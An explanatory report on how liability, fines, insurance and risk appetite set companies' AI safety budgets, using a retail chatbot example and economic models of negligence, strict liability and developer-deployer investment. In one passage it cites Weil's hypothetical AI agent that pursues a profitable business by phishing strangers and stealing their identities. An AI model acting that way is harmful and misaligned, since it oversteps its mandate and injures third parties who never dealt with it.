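# How liability and financial risk drive company spending on AI safety

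## What is a company deciding when it decides how much safety to pay for?

Safety spending is the money and staff time a company puts into preventing, detecting or limiting harm from its products and systems. Part of the reason for this spending is financial, since harm can lead to court damages, fines, recalls, lost customers or higher insurance bills. Carmakers and companies that hold data worth stealing have faced these risks for decades, and companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) now face them too. No company spends as much on safety as it could, so its leaders settle on an amount, sometimes after long debate and sometimes without discussing it at all.

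Suppose a retailer puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about orders and refunds. Many shops are doing this. The Australian supermarket chain Woolworths has upgraded one chatbot, Olive, with AI and plans to turn another into an "agentic" assistant for its loyalty scheme, which would carry out tasks as well as answer questions, according to iTnews' *Woolworths to remake its 'Everyday' chatbot into an agentic loyalty assistant*. The retailer in our example buys the underlying language model from another company. The things that can go wrong are mostly mundane. The chatbot might quote a refund policy the shop does not have, show one customer another customer's order history, or issue a voucher to someone who tricks it.

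The retailer can buy a good deal of protection against this. It can pay people to test the chatbot with both ordinary and awkward questions before launch, and to test it again after every change. It can monitor live conversations, limit which customer records the chatbot can open, and require an employee to approve refunds above a certain sum. It can also make one employee responsible for the whole problem, hire an outside firm to audit the chatbot, and buy insurance to cover some of the remaining losses. New Zealand's Commerce Commission, which enforces consumer law, recommends a cheaper set of measures. According to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026), the Commission wants businesses to know where they use AI, review AI-written content before publishing it, test chatbots regularly, keep records and train staff. The retailer must still decide how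 often "regularly" is, and how many wrong answers to accept.

### Risk appetite and the budget

Risk appetite is managers' term for the amount and kind of risk that a company's leaders choose to accept in pursuit of its goals. The standard wording comes from COSO, a body sponsored by five American accounting and auditing associations. *Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite* (Rittenberg and Martens, 2012), a guide that COSO commissioned, defines it as the amount of risk, "on a broad level", that an organisation will accept "in pursuit of value". *Risk Appetite Explained*, from the risk managers' association Airmic, defines it as the amount and type of risk that an organisation will "pursue or retain".

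The UN CEB's *Guidelines on Risk Appetite Statements* (2025), which a coordinating board of United Nations agencies wrote for its members, justifies accepting some risk on the grounds that seeking zero risk is "prohibitively costly". The retailer could push the chatbot's error rate close to zero by having an employee check every reply, but that might cost as much as paying the employee to write the replies.

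*Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how risk appetite leads to spending. The guide is about cybersecurity, but the process is much the same for other risks. Senior leaders set priorities and, in the same step, issue a statement of risk appetite and direction on budgets, such as authority to spend. Managers below them translate the appetite into risk tolerances, which are specific, measurable limits. Technical teams then choose precautions that keep each system within its limits and report the remaining risk, and the leaders adjust in response. In one of the guide's invented examples, the leaders of a global retailer want to minimise disruption to customer-facing websites, and the matching tolerance lets regional managers permit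 outages of up to four hours for no more than 5% of customers.

For the chatbot, the board might declare a low appetite for misleading customers about their money. The head of customer service turns that into a limit of one wrong refund answer per 1,000 conversations. Testing then finds four. Somebody now has to find the money to get from four to one. As COSO puts it in *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017), "every risk could be considered a request for resources". Rittenberg and Martens therefore want boards to consider risk appetite when they approve budgets.

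Quinn and colleagues note that managers may also ask for a looser limit on risk when neither precautions nor insurance will bring a risk within the current one. So although a company's appetite for risk shapes its safety budget, a tight budget can also lead it to accept more risk.

Some of the worked examples in these guides openly set the limit on risk at the point where further precaution stops being worth the money to the organisation that pays for it. Rittenberg and Martens describe a maker of engineered wood with a target of one flaw per 1,000 board feet. Production staff may let that rise to 1.5 flaws if cheaper raw material saves at least 10%. Quinn and colleagues imagine a university that tolerates the loss or theft of up to 10% of its students' laptops, because preventing the losses would probably cost more than the laptops. That tolerance holds only if the university bans sensitive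 information from the laptops.

It is less clear how many companies work this way. Rittenberg and Martens cite a 2011 survey in which fewer than half of respondents had a formal process for developing and communicating risk appetite, and in PwC's *Are companies thinking systematically about AI risk?* (2026), 51% of companies had formalised their approach to AI risk. The others still accept some amount of risk, but they haven't written it down, so an outsider can only infer it from what they buy.

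### Four responses, of which two reduce harm

Once a team has identified a risk, it estimates the expected loss, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by what the harm would cost. (Quinn and colleagues call this product "exposure", though that word is better kept for everything a company stands to lose if the harm occurs.) The team compares the estimate with its limit and picks a response. The usual responses are to avoid, reduce, transfer or accept the risk, and NIST lists the same four in its playbook for AI risk.

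The retailer can avoid the refund risk by stopping the chatbot from discussing refunds. It can reduce the risk by testing the chatbot, monitoring it, or having an employee approve refunds. It can transfer the risk by buying insurance or getting the model's supplier to promise to cover certain losses. Or it can accept the risk by launching the chatbot anyway and paying for its mistakes.

Only the first two help a customer who might get a wrong answer about a refund. Insurance alone changes who pays for the mistake but not how likely it is, and acceptance changes neither. Transferring a risk can sometimes also reduce it. Quinn and colleagues count outsourcing payment-card processing to a specialist as transfer, and the specialist may well be more careful with card numbers than a shop would be. An insurer might also require precautions before it sells a policy. But a company can bring a risk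 within its appetite, and truthfully tell its board so, without making anyone safer.

### How harm reaches the accounts

Harm affects how much a company spends on safety only if the company itself bears the cost. This can happen in several ways, some of which pass on only part of the cost.

Damages are the most direct cost. *Courts to Companies* (PYMNTS, 2026) recounts how Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days, although the airline had no such policy. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but in February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and held the airline liable. One bereavement discount is a trivial sum for an airline. The same wrong answer to ten thousand passengers would be a significant expense if they all claimed, but many would not. *AI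 Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) describes a car dealer that revoked its chatbot's offer to a customer for being too good. Because a company pays damages only when someone presses a claim, the dealer would pay nothing unless the customer pursued one.

Fines do not depend on individual customers pursuing claims. In New Zealand, a business faces a fine of up to NZ$600,000 for misleading consumers, and each breach may bring a separate penalty. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a business up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, according to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. The fines regulators actually impose are usually a better guide than the maximum, but there is little evidence so far. The CMA's first fine under these powers was £4.2 million against the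 AA, a British motoring company, for misleading pricing unrelated to AI. Travers Smith's *Consumer Law* (2026) notes that the AA also had to make substantial refunds.

A fine can also be too small to change a company's behavior. Rittenberg and Martens report that some companies knowingly accept a high regulatory risk because the fines cost much less than complying. One of them ignored health and safety rules and paid the fines, but its leaders had not realized that the government could shut down its operations.

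The rough equivalent of a product recall is for the retailer to switch the chatbot off, send the questions back to its staff and pay to rebuild it. Customers may also leave. *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a European study in which people who saw wrong advice from an AI shopping assistant felt much more strongly that the service had let them down. The results suggest that trust, more than the error alone, may determine whether they keep using the tool or buy what it recommends. This is evidence of what people report after an error, and it does not show that sales fell.

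Investors can react before any harm has happened. Rittenberg and Martens describe a defence contractor that staked its survival on a new type of military vehicle. It told investors about the risk, and its share price fell to historic lows. Insurers also look ahead, and they may charge a company that looks dangerous a higher premium or exclude the risk it worries about from its policy.

### Who bears the cost

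The retailer here is a deployer, a company that uses an AI model in its own products or operations. The company that trained the model and supplies it to others is a developer. Consumer regulators hold the deployer responsible first. Under the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, a business is responsible for an AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if someone else designed or provides the agent. The New Zealand guidance likewise covers tools from outside suppliers. This puts the cost on the company that knows its own refund policy but usually cannot retrain the model, so there are some precautions that only the developer can take.

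Other costs fall on third parties, people who have no dealings with the company. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) separates these harms from harms to users. An unhappy user can demand compensation or go to a competitor, which gives the company some reason to be careful. Weil imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal strangers' identities. The strangers were never customers, so they cannot take their business elsewhere. Their loss is an externality, a cost of a company's activity that others bear. Weil expects companies to underinvest in protecting such people unless the law intervenes.

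The law can make a company pay for harm under either of two basic rules. Under negligence, the company pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was.

### Safety, security, privacy and governance

Companies rarely have a budget line called "safety". In principle, safety spending is distinct from spending on security, privacy and governance. Safety spending keeps a company's chatbot from harming people in ordinary use, for instance by misstating a refund rule. Security spending keeps attackers from breaking into the chatbot or using it to harm the company. Privacy spending keeps the company's handling of personal data lawful, and governance spending pays for the policies, approvals, records and board reports that show who decided what.

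One purchase often serves several of these purposes. Suppose the retailer pays for a system that stores every conversation. Customer service searches the log for wrong answers, the security team searches it for attempts to trick the AI, and an auditor wants it as evidence. The privacy team worries about how long the company keeps customers' names and addresses. Which budget covers the system may depend on who asked for it first. Staff time is even harder to classify, because the engineer who writes the tests probably also builds the product.

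Companies have a financial reason to combine safety work further with security and governance. COSO notes that executives often complain about the cost of risk management, compliance and control relative to their value, and it recommends coordinating that work more efficiently. Good coordination saves money but makes it harder to see how much is spent on each. A published figure for "security" may therefore include a fair amount of safety spending, and very little of a "governance" figure may go toward preventing a chatbot from misleading users.

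### The claim

The financial explanation of safety spending is that companies spend roughly in proportion to what harm would cost them, regardless of what it would cost everyone else.

In a made-up example, the retailer's chatbot handles 500,000 conversations a year and gives four wrong refund answers per 1,000, or 2,000 in total. If one in ten of those customers insists and gets NZ$60 that the retailer did not owe, the mistakes cost NZ$12,000 a year. A testing programme that costs NZ$15,000 a year and cuts the rate to one per 1,000 would save only NZ$9,000, so the retailer does not buy it. If the retailer also faces a 2% chance each year of a NZ$600,000 penalty, its expected loss rises by another NZ$12,000. If testing cuts that chance by three-quarters too, it saves NZ$18,000 in all, and the retailer buys it. The penalty changes the decision by raising the retailer's share of the cost, although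 the chatbot is no more dangerous than before. Economists' formal models of this choice use the same logic.

If the claim is right, safety spending should rise when courts, regulators, customers or insurers make harm more expensive for the company, and be low where third parties bear the loss. But the claim could be wrong. A regulator may order a precaution, or a large customer may refuse to buy without it, and then the company pays for it regardless of its expected loss. Some leaders may spend more than the expected loss justifies because they do not want to hurt people. Others may miscalculate the loss, like the company that budgeted for fines but never considered a shutdown.

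## How does the prospect of paying for harm set a safety budget?

The invented retailer bought a testing programme for its chatbot once the programme saved more than it cost. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand used much the same comparison as a test of negligence. An unattended barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk with its cargo, and Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard. Under his formula, an owner who skips a precaution is negligent if the burden of the precaution (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) times the loss it would cause (L). Hand thought this owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

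The formula needs to be applied carefully because few precautions remove a risk completely. Suppose each of a courier company's vans has a 1% chance a year of an accident that does $200,000 of harm to a pedestrian, an expected loss of $2,000 per van. Driver training costs $500 per van and halves the chance of an accident. Adding a camera costs another $600 and lowers the chance to 0.3%. The company should buy the training, which prevents $1,000 of expected harm, but skip the camera, which prevents only another $400. This is true even though the two together cost $1,100 and prevent $1,400 of expected harm.

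### The cheapest level of care

Economists replace these separate steps with a smooth curve. Let x be spending on precautions, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and H the harm an accident does. The total cost of accidents and their prevention is x + p(x)H. More spending raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest when −p′(x)H = 1, where p′(x) is the change in probability, a negative number, from spending one more dollar. At the best budget, then, the last dollar spent on precautions prevents one dollar of expected harm.

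*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980), by the economist Steven Shavell, uses this approach to compare the two basic liability rules. Strict liability leads a company to take the best level of care by making it pay for all the harm it causes. The courier pays for every accident, so its own costs equal the total costs. It expects to pay $2,000 per van with no precautions, $1,500 with training, and $1,700 with training and a camera, so it buys only the training.

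Under a negligence rule, the courier makes the same choice but pays less. Suppose courts regard training as reasonable care. A courier that skips it still expects to pay $2,000 per van, while one that buys it spends $500 and owes nothing if an accident happens anyway. The camera would cost another $600 and bring the company no benefit. So the courier again buys only the training, but injured pedestrians now bear the remaining $1,000 of expected harm.

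This only works if courts set the standard at the right level. If they require too little, the company does only that much. If they require somewhat too much, the company will often comply, because falling just short makes it liable for the whole loss. If courts required cameras, a courier would buy them, since $1,100 is less than the $1,500 it would expect to pay with training alone. Under strict liability, courts need to measure the harm but can leave the company to work out which precautions are worth buying.

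The rules also differ in how much of a risky activity they allow. Suppose the courier could add a van that earns $1,200 a year before training and accidents. Under negligence, it pays $500 for training, keeps $700 and runs the van. Under strict liability, the van costs $1,500 and loses $300, so the courier doesn't add it, which is the better result once the pedestrians' losses are counted. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* makes the general point that, under negligence, an injurer who takes due care ignores the accidents he still causes, so he expands the activity until doing more would no longer benefit him.

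A court could in principle ask whether the extra van was worth the danger, but according to Weil, courts ask narrower questions in practice. If the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worthwhile or a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, by asking whether a company used well-established safety practices and not whether it should have built that kind of system.

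Courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, objects to the second condition because it exempts common activities even when they are dangerous. American product law combines strict liability with negligence. A manufacturer is liable for a faulty unit no matter how careful it was, but it is usually liable for a faulty design only if a safer one was available at reasonable cost, a test close to Hand's comparison. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, traces this treatment of designs to guidance that the American Law Institute published in 1998.

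### A worked budget

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, who taught accounting at the University of Maryland, gave the curve a definite shape. They were interested in information security. In their model a company starts with a probability v of suffering a breach, and after it spends z on security the probability is

v / (αz + 1)^β

The higher α and β are, the faster the probability falls as spending rises, though each dollar helps less than the one before. The company chooses its spending z to minimize z + Lv/(αz + 1)^β, where L is the loss the company itself would bear. When β is 1, the best z is (√(αvL) − 1)/α, or zero if that is negative.

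Suppose a company has a 50% chance of a breach that would cost it $10 million, β is 1, and α is 0.00001 per dollar. Then αvL is 50, its square root is about 7.07, and the best budget is about $607,000. Spending that much lowers the probability of a breach to 7.1% and the expected loss from $5 million to about $707,000. Spending another $100,000 would prevent only about $88,000 of expected loss.

Now suppose the breach still does $10 million of harm, but the company bears only a fifth of it and the people whose data leaks bear the rest. For the company L is now $2 million. Its best budget falls to about $216,000, and the remaining probability rises to 15.8%. The same formula gives the budget for other shares:

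| Share of the harm the company bears | Company's best budget | Remaining probability | Budget plus expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200% | $900,000 | 5.0% | $1.40 million |
| 100% | $607,000 | 7.1% | $1.31 million |
| 50% | $400,000 | 10.0% | $1.40 million |
| 20% | $216,000 | 15.8% | $1.80 million |
| 2% | $0 | 50.0% | $5.00 million |

The safety budget rises with the company's share of the harm, but not in proportion. Cutting the share by 80% cuts the budget by a little under two-thirds. But at a share of 2%, the company spends nothing on safety when it faces a 50% chance of a $10 million disaster, because the first dollar spent would barely pay for itself.

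A share of 200% is possible because a company can lose more than its victims do. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) recounts that Audi's sales fell by 69% after reports in the mid-1980s that its cars accelerated suddenly. A US study later found that the drivers were at fault. Customers who leave in a panic can push a company to spend more on safety than the harm justifies.

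### The 37% ceiling

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss before any spending. The company in the example spends 12%. When β is 1, the best budget is at most 25% of the expected loss, and this limit rises towards 37% as β grows.

A company's best safety budget is at most 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect if it spent nothing, provided that every earlier dollar removed at least as large a fraction of the remaining expected loss as the last one. Suppose that at the best budget z, one more dollar would remove a fraction r of the remaining expected loss. At that point, a dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, so the remaining loss must be 1/r dollars. Because earlier dollars removed at least the fraction r, the original expected loss was at least e^(rz)/r dollars. The budget is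 therefore at most rz·e^(−rz) of the original loss, and that expression never exceeds 1/e.

Some precautions, however, work only when bought in full. A hospital might be able to remove a 50% risk of a $10 million breach only by replacing its whole records system for $4 million. The expected loss is $5 million, so the replacement is worth buying even though it costs 80% of that amount.

Gordon and Loeb proved the 37% ceiling for two families of curves and left open whether it held more widely. In 2006 Jan Willemson constructed a curve that met their general conditions but justified spending up to 50% of the expected loss. Under slightly looser conditions, the justified spending could come arbitrarily close to 100%. That same year, Kjell Hausken showed that the ceiling can also fail when early spending achieves little and later spending achieves a lot, as might happen if a company must hire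 a security team before any of its tools are useful. A company that treats 37% as a general rule could therefore turn down precautions worth buying.

The model also assumes that the company cares only about its average costs, makes a single decision, and knows how well its precautions work. It assumes that spending changes the probability of a breach but not its size, and that attackers don't change their targets or methods in response. Few companies could state their own α with any confidence. The model is more useful for showing which way a budget should move than for setting an exact amount.

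The same curve appears in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), which models a chatbot that might, for example, give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The cost of such errors falls as developers add safety-training data, following a formula mathematically identical to one of Gordon and Loeb's. Tsoy bases the formula on neural scaling laws, the regular patterns by which a model's errors shrink as its training data grows. The analysis also covers bargaining between several firms but leaves out catastrophic risks.

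### Why a company may not bear the full loss

A company can easily end up paying for only one-fifth of the harm it causes. This happens if half of its victims discover what harmed them, half of those make a claim, and claimants recover 80% of their losses on average.

The first obstacle is often discovering the harm. Polinsky and Shavell note that customers are less likely to notice harms that are small or rare, hard to trace to a product, delayed by years, or concealed. Sales may then hardly fall. For example, if the retailer's chatbot wrongly refuses a customer a refund, the customer may believe it.

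Many people who do know about the harm will not sue, because suing over NZ$60 would cost more than they could win. A class action can get around this by combining thousands of small claims. Even victims with large losses tend to settle for less than the full amount. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, think a settlement of half the sum claimed is, if anything, generous for the average product case. They also put lawyers' fees at 25% to 40% of what the victim wins, which makes suing even less attractive.

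Then the victim must prove that the company caused the harm. Suppose ten people in every 1,000 normally get a certain disease, and a company's chemical raises that to 14. The chemical causes four cases, but there is a 71% chance that any given patient would have fallen ill anyway. If courts require each patient to show that the chemical was more likely than not the cause, all 14 lose and the company pays nothing. If the chemical had raised the number to 22, all of them might win, and the company would pay for ten cases it didn't cause. In a negligence case, the victim must also identify a precaution that the company should have taken. Weil warns that this may be impossible when an AI agent causes harm in a way that no known precaution would have stopped.

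Contracts can block a claim that would otherwise succeed. Most software comes "as is", under terms that disclaim all liability for the developer. According to Hyperdimensional, makers of physical products once used similar disclaimers until courts threw them out, but courts still mostly uphold them for software. A disclaimer doesn't block claims from people who never agreed to it. A company's resources also limit what it pays, which matters most when the harm could exceed everything it owns.

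The people who set the safety budget may have left the company before the loss arrives. Suppose a manager has a 20% chance of leaving each year, and a shortcut taken now would lead to lawsuits in five years. The manager has only about a one-in-three chance of still being there when the lawsuits come. The company bears the whole loss, but the manager may treat it as a third of its size. Paying managers partly in shares that they must hold for years would help, as would investors who spotted the shortcut early.

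Courts could in theory make up for the missing claims. If a company pays in only one out of five cases, awarding five times the harm would make its expected payment equal to the full harm. This is one argument for punitive damages, which go beyond what the victim lost. But someone would have to estimate how many cases never reached court, and those cases have the least information available.

### Equal losses, different budgets

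Two companies with the same expected loss can have good reasons to spend different amounts, one being that their precautions may not work equally well. Suppose a second company also faces a 50% chance of a $10 million loss, but each dollar it spends is ten times as effective, so α is 0.0001. Its best budget is about $214,000, roughly a third of the first company's $607,000, and its remaining risk is 2.2% instead of 7.1%. At the other extreme, a company whose precautions hardly work should spend nothing. So a small budget could be a sign of neglect, of very good precautions, or of a problem that nobody knows how to fix.

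The size of the possible loss matters too. A 50% chance of losing $10 million and a 5% chance of losing $100 million have the same expected loss, and Gordon and Loeb's formula gives both the same budget. A large bank might treat them alike, but the second could bankrupt a company worth $80 million. Its owners might pay extra to avoid that, or decide against it because they can't lose more than the company is worth. Hyperdimensional argues that the costs of extreme harms are so large that managers tend to ignore them instead of paying for precautions.

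Companies' safety spending also differs for more ordinary reasons. A company with 20 chatbots can spread the cost of one set of tests across all of them. A company that has just had an accident will probably estimate a higher chance of another. Under negligence law, a company has reason to favour precautions that a court will recognise, such as written policies and test records, over ones that prevent more harm but are harder to demonstrate.

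### Does liability add much?

The models show how a company should respond if harm becomes more expensive, but not how much liability adds when customers and regulators already punish unsafe products. Polinsky and Shavell argue that product liability, a manufacturer's liability for harm to its own customers, adds little for many products. They doubt that it is worth its cost for many products that sell widely.

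Polinsky and Shavell point out that Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% in 1982, after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Safety can also attract customers, as it has for Volvo. Widely sold products get the most attention from journalists and regulators, so their makers have a lot to lose even if nobody sues. Polinsky and Shavell accept that liability can help when neither buyers nor regulators see the value of a safety feature. For example, the threat of a lawsuit might persuade a lawnmower manufacturer to fit a shield that stops the mower from throwing stones. But they add that a court could miss the shield's value for the same reason buyers and regulators did.

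Some evidence on whether liability makes products safer comes from periods when product liability grew sharply. American makers of small private aircraft spent $24 million on defending and paying claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. The rate of fatal accidents had been falling for years, but it fell more slowly during and after this increase. John Graham's statistical study of American motor-vehicle deaths from 1950 to 1988 found that liability had essentially no effect on them. Lawsuits against makers of a childhood vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from an average of two a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87. The vaccine stayed the same, but its price rose twenty-fold and over a million fewer preschool children received it.

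The vaccine also shows a drawback of restraining an activity by raising its price. Having fewer courier vans may be good if each one does more harm than good, but having fewer vaccinations is not, because a vaccinated child also protects others. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* raises a related worry about innovation. Courts find new products harder to judge than familiar ones, and if they are biased against novel risks, companies may hold back products that would have been safer overall.

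The liability system is also expensive to run, a cost Shavell's original comparison deliberately left out. One nationwide survey found that victims receive 46 cents of every dollar defendants pay. Polinsky and Shavell compare the system to a cash machine that charges $100 for every $100 withdrawal. They also think liability adds less to victims' compensation than it appears to, because most Americans have some insurance against medical costs and other losses.

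Goldberg and Zipursky reply that the evidence is far too weak to support this conclusion, because there are few studies, the data are rough, and aircraft and vaccines are unusual products. An aircraft maker has to keep its planes from crashing whatever the law requires. They also cite a 1983 study by George Eads and Peter Reuter, who interviewed executives at large firms and found that liability influenced product design more than regulation or reputation did, though the executives often couldn't tell what the law required of them.

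Goldberg and Zipursky's best point is that none of the research on aircraft, cars and vaccines tried to find out how safe products would be with no liability at all. Manufacturers were already liable for negligence before courts adopted stricter rules in the 1960s and 1970s, so the studies measured the effect of adding stricter liability. Shavell's own model supports them. If courts set the negligence standard well, switching to strict liability should leave care unchanged, so a study could find no effect on care even if liability as a whole had a large one. This doesn't fully explain the aircraft figures, because a nearly ninefold rise in costs should have pushed manufacturers to do more if they had been doing too little.

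Goldberg and Zipursky also doubt that markets and regulators would work as well on their own. Lawsuits uncover facts that journalists then report and regulators act on. Markets can be slow. Defective Bridgestone/Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall. Even if liability added nothing to safety, it would still let injured people hold a manufacturer to account, which a fall in sales does not.

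*A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) replies that the critics misstate Polinsky and Shavell's position. The two had never proposed abolishing liability for all widely sold products, and they had acknowledged that lawsuits can alert buyers and regulators. They say that Goldberg and Zipursky cite no study in which product liability reduced accident rates, and call the case for it easy without discussing its legal costs. Much of the disagreement is about who has the burden of proof, and with so little evidence either way, whichever side has it will probably lose.

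The dispute matters most when a company would otherwise bear little of the loss, because liability then adds the most to its safety budget. Suppose, in the worked budget, that customers and regulators already make a company bear 80% of a $10 million loss. It spends about $532,000 on safety, and liability for the remaining 20% raises that to $607,000. If the company would otherwise bear nothing, liability for 20% of the loss raises its budget from zero to $216,000, almost three times the $75,000 increase in the first case.

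Companies bear the least for the harm they cause when the victims are strangers, who can't respond by taking their business elsewhere. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion in the quarter after one of its tankers, the Exxon Valdez, spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. Polinsky and Shavell therefore consider the case for liability to strangers stronger than the case for product liability. Goldberg and Zipursky point out that this argument holds only if liability makes companies more careful.

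## Who pays for safety when one company builds the model and another uses it?

The courier company chose its own precautions and paid for its own accidents. The safety of the retailer's chatbot depends on both the retailer and the company that developed the model. If the developer does more safety work, the retailer may do less, so extra spending by one company doesn't always make customers safer.

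Tsoy models this situation with one developer that sells access to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies that each want a chatbot. The agencies save money on staff but bear the consequences of the chatbot's mistakes, such as a damaged reputation or penalties from regulators. The developer bears none of these consequences, and it gains from safety only because agencies will pay more for a safer model.

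### How the model works

The companies act in this order:

1. The developer decides how much to spend on safety.
2. Each deployer negotiates an access fee with the developer.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add for its own chatbot.
4. The deployers compete for customers by deciding how much to sell.

Each company considers the later steps when it makes a decision. A developer that trains a safer model in the first step can ask for a higher fee in the second, because deployers expect to add less training and pay for fewer accidents.

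Safety spending here means buying training examples, such as conversations in which the chatbot declines to give legal advice. If s is the total amount of safety training behind a deployer's chatbot, the deployer's cost per sale is

a + b / s^β

This is the same curve as Gordon and Loeb's. The first term, a, is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, including ordinary running costs. The penalty b is the extra cost of imperfect training, and it rises if each accident becomes more expensive. The exponent β measures how quickly more examples reduce accidents.

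Both companies contribute to the total, s = k + n^ρ, where k is the number of examples the deployer collects and n is the number the developer collects, counting the model's baseline safety as one. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the developer's general examples carry over to the deployer's task. If ρ is 0.5, then 250,000 of the developer's examples do as much for a travel agency as 500 that the agency collects itself, but the developer's examples help every agency at once.

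Each deployer adds examples until the next one costs as much as it saves. Let λ be the price of an example and A the profit a deployer loses when its cost per sale rises by one unit. The deployer wants to minimise Abs^(−β) + λk, and the cheapest total is

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

It subtracts whatever the developer has already contributed and buys the rest, so its own spending is max(0, k_m − n^ρ) examples.

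Suppose β is 1, ρ is 0.5 and an agency's target k_m is 1,000. The developer has collected 250,000 examples, which are worth 500 to the agency, so the agency buys another 500. If the developer collects 640,000, its contribution rises to 800 and the agency buys only 200. The total is still 1,000, so the agency's customers are no safer. The agency stops buying once the developer reaches a million examples, and the developer's extra work raises the total only after that point.

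Suppose higher fines quadruple the accident penalty b. With β at 1, the target is the square root of bA/λ, so it doubles to 2,000. If the developer stays at 250,000 examples, the agency triples its purchases from 500 to 1,500. Accidents become half as frequent, but each one costs four times as much, so the agency pays twice as much for accidents as before.

### Too much safety, and too little

Tsoy finds that competition pushes deployers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, which adds to its own profit but not to the industry's. With five deployers selling fairly close substitutes (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical products), total safety training for each chatbot under Tsoy's formulas is about 1.9 times the level that is best for industry profit.

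That is "too much" only for shareholders. Tsoy also calculates the level that maximizes the sum of profits and shoppers' gains from their purchases, and in the same example the deployers exceed it by about 9%. But this sum leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to shoppers. Including that harm could raise or lower the best level, because a safer chatbot is cheaper to run, so deployers sell more and there are more chances for accidents.

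More competition does not always increase safety. In this example, going from two deployers to five lowers each one's safety target by about 20%, because each has a smaller business to protect.

The developer, by contrast, pays for all of its examples but recovers only part of the savings they produce, through the fee. If it captures half the savings through a flat subscription and ρ is 0.5, it collects only a quarter of the examples that would maximise combined profit. A usage-based fee makes the shortfall worse because it raises the deployers' cost per sale. The deployers would be willing to pay for more examples if they acted together, but each negotiates alone.

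In the travel agencies' case, this shortfall wastes money but doesn't make anyone less safe. Each agency makes up the difference to reach its own target, so several agencies separately buy protection that the developer could have provided to all of them for less. Customers are less safe only if the developer would otherwise have trained the model beyond the agencies' target.

### What a regulator could do

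In Tsoy's model, a regulator can raise the total amount of safety training in several ways, each with its own cost.

| Measure | When it raises total safety training | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for deployers | When the minimum exceeds their own target | Deployers may stop using the model |
| Minimum standard for the developer | When its contribution alone exceeds the deployers' target | The developer may leave the market |
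| Higher fines for accidents | When training can prevent most of the accidents | Lower profits and slower adoption |
| Subsidy for deployers' training | When deployers still do some of their own | Public money |
| Subsidy for the developer's training | When deployers do none of their own | Public money |

In Tsoy's model, moving existing liability from deployers to the developer doesn't change safety spending, because the developer raises its fee by enough to cover its new costs. This result assumes that the developer and each deployer negotiate over the deployer's safety training as well as the fee. Adding new liability raises safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents, but it can lower spending if it mainly takes away the profits that made the business worth protecting.

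These results apply only to small, frequent errors, not to catastrophic harm. The analysis assumes perfect enforcement, with accurate audits and fines large enough that nobody cheats. It also assumes that the deployers are all alike and that AI doesn't give any of them enough of an advantage to drive the others out of business. Tsoy derives what profit-seeking companies would do but does not check it against what any company has spent.

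### When a weak rule makes AI less safe

In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard may have no effect, but it never lowers total safety. However, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) find in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a weak standard for the deployer alone can leave the final product less safe than it would be with no standard.

In the simplest version of their model, safety is a number, and a safer product earns more revenue. The developer and the deployer agree how to split the revenue before either invests. The developer then brings the AI model to some level of safety, and the deployer can raise that level. Each company's cost grows with the square of the improvement it makes.

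Suppose the developer and the deployer split the revenue evenly. With no regulation, the developer brings safety to 0.25, the deployer raises it to 0.50, and each makes a profit of 0.1875. Now a regulator requires the deployer's product to reach 0.49, slightly below its current level. The developer can then stop investing, because the deployer has to reach 0.49 on its own or give up the product. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, the deployer's falls to about 0.005, and safety falls to 0.49. With an even split, any standard between 0.375 and 0.50 has this effect, so safety can fall by almost a quarter.

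Laufer and colleagues also work out what happens if the companies negotiate the revenue split with the 0.49 rule in mind, to maximize their combined profit. Safety again falls to 0.49, the developer takes 88% of the revenue, and the deployer makes no profit.

Standards for both companies can do much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the deployer must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both companies would like this outcome even without a regulator, but they can't trust each other to deliver it. The deployer moves last, and once the developer has done its part, the deployer would earn more by doing less than it promised.

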